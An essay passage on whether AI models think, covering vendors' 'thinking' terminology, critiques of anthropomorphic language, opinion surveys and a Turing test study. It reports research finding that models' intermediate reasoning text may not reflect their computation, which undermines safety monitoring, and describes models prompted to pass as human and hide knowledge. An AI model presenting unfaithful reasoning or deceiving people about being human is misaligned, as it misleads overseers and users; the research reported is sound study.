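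Developers now call this text, and the stage at which the model produces it, thinking. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, from 2025, tells programmers that the company's model Claude writes out its reasoning in "thinking content blocks" before it responds. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, from 2026, a "thinking model" is one that reasons internally before responding. By 2026 the two companies had a small vocabulary built on the word. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

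| Term | Product | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking | Claude | An arrangement in which the model, and not the programmer, settles whether to produce intermediate text and how much |
| Thinking block | Claude | A section of that text, which programmers receive in encrypted form |
| Thinking level | Gemini | A setting, from minimal to high, for how much thinking the model does, counted in tokens |
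| Raw thoughts | Gemini | The full intermediate text |
| Thought summary | Gemini | A shortened version of the raw thoughts |

Like "memory" before it, "thinking" now has a technical sense, and a programmer can specify how much of it a model does. In Google's documentation, the minimal level limits a model to as few thinking tokens as possible. Anthropic lists "thinking off" as an option for Claude Sonnet 5, while its *Migration guide* describes thinking as "always-on" in Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. These statements are literal, and anyone with access to the products can check them.

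When developers say that a model is thinking, they mean something narrower than Turing did. A model with thinking turned off still answers questions and could play the imitation game, but in the developers' sense it would be playing without thinking. An engineer who says that a model is thinking, meaning that it is at the stage of its output called thinking, is not siding with Turing against Jefferson.

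The developers do not always use "think" in the narrow sense. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes a model that "decides for itself whether to think and how much". A programmer can read this as a statement about which part of the system controls the length of the text, but a reader without that background may well picture someone making up their mind. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that technology firms have strong incentives to market their products as intelligent. Turing expected usage and opinion to change together, but a few companies changed usage by naming a feature, and their customers had to use the word to operate the product.

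### The case against the words

Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, gave the best-known warning about such language before these products appeared, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He accepted that people may say "My phone thinks we're in the car park", and argued that such remarks are harmless because nobody takes them seriously enough to ask a watch to get the time right next time. With language models, he wrote, "things can get a little blurry". People do ask a chatbot to try again, and researchers had found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results.

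Shanahan advised people to keep reminding themselves that the model estimates what text is likely to come next. A model that completes "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little" has information about which words follow which, but nobody would say it therefore knows a fact, because "Twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state one. He argued that predicting "Burundi" after a question about Rwanda's southern neighbour is likewise different from knowing where Burundi is.

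Some readers took Shanahan to mean that language models can never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he replied that he was writing about how words are used and had no theory of what belief really is. He suggests that the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that find things out by looking. A simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot and see whether it is full of water. The need for caution lessens as engineers add cameras, web searches, the ability to run code and finally a body. On that view, warnings written for the chatbots of 2022 apply less strongly to models that search and run programs.

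Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling a model's intermediate text "thinking". They trained models to find paths through mazes, giving each model the maze, a record of the steps that a standard search algorithm took, and the resulting path. They then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that the steps had nothing to do with the maze. These models solved mazes as well as the first ones or better. A model trained on complex mazes often failed on a grid with no walls, a trivial problem, after producing an extremely long record. They conclude that neither the content of the text nor its length is a reliable sign of how a model reached its answer.

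The group is worried about trust. In another of its studies, people who saw the intermediate text or a summary of it were more confident in the model's answer, whether or not it was right. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), also from this research, warns against relying on the text to monitor models for safety until there is better evidence that it corresponds to their internal computations. Other researchers have asked developers to keep the text readable so that it can be used for such monitoring.

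The maze models learned a single task, and Kambhampati and colleagues accept that they cannot check the text of general models in the same way. They also agree that models give better answers when they write this text. Their evidence therefore doesn't rule out using "thinking" as the name of a stage in the process. But it counts against treating the text as a record that users can rely on, which Google comes close to doing when it says that thought summaries "offer insights into the model's internal reasoning process".

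In June 2023 the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook is a standard reference in American newsrooms, added an entry on ChatGPT. PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules for ChatGPT, “Woke” and More* (2023) reproduces its advice to avoid attributing human characteristics to such tools, "since they do not have thoughts or feelings". The AP followed this with general guidance on AI, which also tells journalists not to use gendered pronouns for these tools, according to Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. The AP thus discourages reporters from writing that machines think, which is close to the reverse of what Turing predicted. Low counts of mental verbs in the news therefore partly reflect journalists' compliance with style rules. The AP is more accepting of verbs of action. According to Roush's *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (2026), the stylebook's 2026 edition has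 an entry for "AI agent", a system designed to act autonomously on someone's behalf.

Other critics care mostly about who gets the blame. When NBC News reported that the chatbot Grok had apologised for antisemitic posts, *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* called the framing malpractice, because the company xAI built and ran Grok and had posted the statement. Glessmer (2026) summarises a list of replacement phrases by Nanna Inie and colleagues that follows the same principle, changing "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT". The list also replaces "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", a term few people are likely to use in conversation.

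### Shorthand or plain description?

The usual defence of mental verbs is that they save time. Shanahan himself is happy to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of", since the accurate version would have to describe weights and strings of characters. Ibrahim and Cheng add that human comparisons have helped researchers invent useful techniques, including step-by-step prompting, although they think the field now depends on them too much. Mackiewicz considers strict lists of forbidden words a mistake, because the same verb can be humanising in one sentence and not in another. According to Shardlow and colleagues, a 2024 study by Inie and colleagues found that humanising terms alone did not affect how much people trusted a system, which casts some doubt on the harm such terms do.

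This defence is sound for conversation, but it does little to support Turing's prediction, because a speaker who calls a verb shorthand is no longer claiming that it is literally true.

A bolder defence is that the verbs literally describe what the machine does, just as McDermott had argued that an aeroplane really flies. Producing intermediate text tends to improve the machine's answer, much as working on paper does for a person. If "thinking" means any process that comes before an answer and improves it, then reasoning models think, and Kambhampati's maze results are no objection. But this definition is so broad that Jefferson could have accepted it in 1949 and still denied that wireless valves think.

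Most of the dated counts stop at or before the end of 2024, when the first models with a thinking stage were new. Later counts of "think" are likely to be higher because "thinking" is now the name of a setting. Researchers would have to separate programmers who set thinking to low from users who believe the model has a mind. Even then, they would know only what people had written, not whether anyone had objected.

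## What the public and experts have believed since large language models

### The public

In January 2025 most American users of language models said the models acted, at least a little, as if they could think. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports an Elon University survey of 500 adult users, at a time when 52 per cent of US adults used language models. Interviewers asked whether people felt the model they used most "acts like it" can think and reason. Fourteen per cent answered "much of the time", 25 per cent "some of the time", 31 per cent "at least a small amount of the time" and 18 per cent "not at all", while 13 per cent did not know. The answers were almost the same when the question was whether the model acts as if it understands the user.

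In 1971, by comparison, 77 per cent of Canadians rejected the statement that computers can think the way humans can. Opinion has probably moved since then, but by less than these figures suggest, because the Canadians were judging a stronger claim than the Americans were. A model that "acts like" it can think may only be imitating thought, so someone who agreed with Searle could have answered "much of the time" without contradicting themselves. The most common "yes" was also the weakest, and the American survey sampled only people who used language models.

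People who have more contact with the machines are now more likely to believe that they think, whereas in the Canadian survey such people were less likely to. In the Elon survey, 79 per cent of users who regularly held spoken conversations with a model said that it acts as if it can think and reason, compared with 51 per cent of users who never held them. Talking to a model may have persuaded them, or people who already believed this may have chosen to talk to it more.

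Turing's forecast was about educated opinion, but Rainie reports less about education. Users with college degrees were more likely than others to say that the models were "a lot less smart" than themselves. That answer may reflect their view of their own intelligence as much as their view of the models.

In July 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. According to YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, 33 per cent chose better, 29 per cent worse and 25 per cent about the same. Taken literally, all three answers imply that AI thinks, although someone who believes that it cannot think at all might well have chosen "worse". The wording is also evidence of how people talk about AI, because YouGov asked the public how well AI thinks without first asking whether it does, and nearly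 nine in ten people gave one of those three answers.

Some of the other answers had little to do with AI. Fifty-two per cent of respondents said that AI is better at thinking than Donald Trump, and 19 per cent said it is worse. Democrats were much more likely to say that AI is smarter than Republicans than to say that it is smarter than Democrats, and Republicans did the reverse. The answers about particular abilities are more useful. More people rated AI above humans than below them on factual knowledge (44 to 18 per cent) and complex reasoning (33 to 28 per cent). On creativity, 25 per cent favoured AI and 37 per cent favoured people, so Ada Lovelace's doubt that a machine could originate anything still has plenty of support.

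How researchers introduce a model also affects the answers they get. Because people find it hard to report what they believe about the nature of AI, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) asked about 40 separate mental capacities. It found that presenting the models as companions changed which capacities people attributed to them. Beliefs that depend on the introduction are not very firm, so small differences between polls deserve little weight.

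Far fewer people say that AI is conscious than say that it thinks. The Sentience Institute, a US research group, asks about both in its survey on AI, morality and sentience (AIMS), which *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes as the first nationally representative study of opinion on sentient AI. Respondents rate AI's capacity for "thinking analytically" from 0 to 100, and separately say whether any existing AI is sentient, meaning able to have experiences. In late 2024, 17 per cent of a national sample of 1,099 adults believed that sentient AI already existed, 45 per cent did not and 38 per cent were unsure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*).

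Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 members of Prolific, an online panel that many researchers use, and only 11 per cent said that sentient AI existed. The panel members were better educated and had more experience of AI, but none of the differences that Pauketat and colleagues examined reliably explained the gap between the samples. People with greater exposure to AI tended to see more of a mind in it, so the analysis does not support the conclusion that knowing more about AI makes people more sceptical.

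The Elon and AIMS figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different samples and very different questions. Still, many Americans probably think a chatbot can reason in some sense but do not think it feels anything, a combination of views Jefferson would have considered confused.

### The game prediction comes true

Turing's prediction about the imitation game came true roughly a quarter of a century late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was human. They analysed 1,023 games.

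The researchers tested the large language models GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta. They also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, to check that the interrogators could recognize a weak chatbot as a machine.

Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two sets of instructions. In the basic version, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. In the "persona" version, they also told it to act like a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang, leaves out full stops and usually replies in fewer than five words. They had picked this version, and the two models that used it, after trying five prompts and seven models.

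The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

| System | Instructions | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | None | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17 | 25 | 21 |

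Turing's limit of 70 per cent correct answers corresponds to a score of at least 30 per cent in this table. With the persona, both models scored well above 30 per cent in both groups. With the basic instructions, they passed 30 per cent among the online workers but fell just short of it among the students.

Jones and Bergen used a harder standard, under which a machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human. Both models met this standard when using the persona, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person.

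Turing's mark looks rather low by comparison. Among the online workers, ELIZA came within three points of it. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought no AI would be so rude or sarcastic, a reason that would have made little sense before polite chatbots became common.

GPT-4 had already passed the 30 per cent mark in an easier version of the game. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each participant talked to one partner and judged whether it was a person. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and the human partners 67 per cent. The version with two witnesses is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person.

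One can object that the models' behaviour came from the persona, which people wrote. Jones and Bergen reply that developers could train a model to behave the same way without instructions, so the source of the behaviour makes no difference. The persona also included an instruction not to show expansive knowledge of the world. Turing had expected something similar, and wrote in 1950 that a machine playing the game would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic.

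The interrogators' methods also suggest that people's idea of what marks someone as human has changed. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were especially likely to be right when they identified the human because a witness did not know something. In 1950, a machine's most obvious giveaway would have been its lack of intelligence, but by 2025 too much knowledge could give it away. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a machine is and does not test intelligence directly.

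### One prediction or two?

If Gonçalves is right that Turing's two predictions amount to one, objections to talk of thinking machines should have faded once machines could play the game this well, but they continued. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (November 2025) described opinion as divided even though ChatGPT had reportedly passed the Turing test in 2023. A month later, in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) accepted that current models "routinely clear the bar of the Turing Test" but denied that they form beliefs. Mays had said in 1952 that a critic could consistently take this position.

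Gonçalves could answer that Turing chose average interrogators, so the change should appear first among ordinary people rather than professors. The surveys give this some support, because the public seems fairly comfortable with questions about how well AI thinks. But the order of events is a problem for him, because the Elon survey took place two months before Jones and Bergen released their result. The users who saw signs of thought in their chatbots therefore cannot have been reacting to it. They were judging from their own conversations, in which they knew they were talking to a machine. Success in the game also did not require any interrogator to believe that a machine thinks, since the interrogators took the successful machine for a person.

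### The dispute among experts

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on language technology in May and June 2022, about half a year before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents were split almost evenly on whether language models understand language. Understanding is not quite the same as thinking, but a researcher who said then that the models understand could expect about half of their colleagues to disagree. The models have changed so much since that the survey is now a historical baseline. Experts have continued to disagree in their publications, but these don't show how many are on each side.

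Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a detailed case against the view that language models think. They describe a model's output as a walk through a network of tokens. At each step the model calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the text so far, and picks one. This procedure does not distinguish true continuations from false ones. So on their account, the model is right only when the likely text happens to be true or when something outside the model constrains it. Larger models estimate the likelihoods better but use the same procedure.

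Quattrociocchi and colleagues then compare human judgement with the workings of a model in seven stages, from perception to judgements of value. A person who hears "say that again and see what happens" knows from the tone of voice that it is a threat, while a model that receives only a transcript may take it as a neutral remark. They concede that recent models are better at recognising sarcasm and emotional tone, but add that the improvement is fragile and usually leaves the models below human level.

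Shanahan suggested that words like "belief" require less caution once engineers connect a model to searches, tools and cameras. Quattrociocchi and colleagues disagree, arguing that such additions make a system more convincing without making it more knowing, and that the model still receives images and sound in processed form and doesn't explore the world with a body. The main question is whether a system that can check its answers against something outside itself is doing part of what a believer does. Shanahan's position seems more natural, because people also use instruments and reference books to correct themselves, and nobody says this makes them merely convincing.

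The description of text generation as a walk is accurate, but it leaves out how the model arrives at the likelihoods. A lecture can also be described as a sequence of words, each more or less likely after the ones before, but that description would not show whether the lecturer was thinking. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) reply to the closely related argument that training a model only to predict text can produce nothing more than memorised patterns. They say this misunderstands optimisation, because a simple goal can have a complicated solution. Natural selection, for example, favours whatever reproduces, and it produced brains. Their reply removes one reason for denying that models think, but does not establish that they do. Keller and Eisenmann also ask for a discussion that takes the differences between humans and models seriously.

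In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) approach the question by asking whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, which they take to require both internal representations and dispositions to act. They review several theories of what makes an internal state represent something in the world, and argue that the models meet key requirements. Quattrociocchi and colleagues disagree, holding that the models contain patterns of language but no representation of the world.

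Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue from rationality that language models do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager reply in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) that even if models lack rationality, they might still think purely by association, as when "salt" makes many people think of "pepper" without giving them a reason to. They believe that if models think at all, this is probably how they do it. They thereby concede a good deal to the sceptics, who accuse the models of roughly this kind of association. Their view also makes it easier to accept that machines think, but only in a much weaker sense than Turing's supporters would have liked.

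In early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with one colleague each from machine learning theory and linguistics, made the bolder claim in *Nature* that language models already have human-level intelligence. *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, asked what "informed readers" made of this and drew 51 responses.

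More capable models may not end the argument. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, traces the disputes to older disagreements about what language and cognition are. Two philosophers can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it reasons, because they already disagreed about what reasoning is.

### This machine, or any machine?

The critics' objections vary in scope, but a different kind of machine could make them all out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to language models of any size, for reasons that would not obviously apply to a machine that explored the world and formed beliefs about it. Stoljar and Zhang's conclusion is also about language models, and the Associated Press's advice to reporters is about products now on sale.

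Searle's argument covers every possible computer program, but not every possible machine. Someone who believes that thought needs a soul, or something else no machine could have, rules out every machine, and no engineering result will change that person's mind. The recent critics discussed here usually make the narrower objection, a real change from Mays's appeal to the dictionary.

Many people who make the narrower objection may still rely on a general assumption that thinking has to be conscious. Masley argues against this assumption in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (30 September 2026). He distinguishes two meanings of "consciousness". One is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be you. The other is having information available to many parts of a mind at once, which a machine could have without feeling anything. He argues that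 thinking mostly needs neither, and that where it does need consciousness, it needs only the second kind, which current models can reproduce.

Masley compares "think" with "lift". Only people and animals used to lift things, but nobody objects to saying that a forklift does. The comparison has the same weakness as McDermott's aeroplane comparison, because nobody disputes what lifting is. Masley's better argument is that people who deny that AI can "really think" often infer that it cannot plan or discover anything new, and therefore that it cannot be very dangerous. Those are predictions about what machines will do, and they can turn out to be false whatever "think" means. A critic who denies only that the machine is conscious avoids this difficulty, but then has no grounds for expecting it to fail at any particular task.

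Masley quotes Turing's prediction about usage and says that people today are "much more wary" of saying that machines think, partly because they fear contributing to hype or sounding deluded. He believes that serious people in 1960, given a current model to play with, would have said at once that it could think. Some surely would have, as Simon and Newell already had about far weaker programs, though Jefferson probably would not have.

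The YouGov poll shows little of the wariness that Masley describes. Most respondents compared AI's thinking with human thinking without apparent difficulty. Such wariness may be more common among people who write about AI for a living. Masley plainly expected to be contradicted, since he calls his claims controversial, begins by listing what he does not mean by them, and needs two long essays to defend them.
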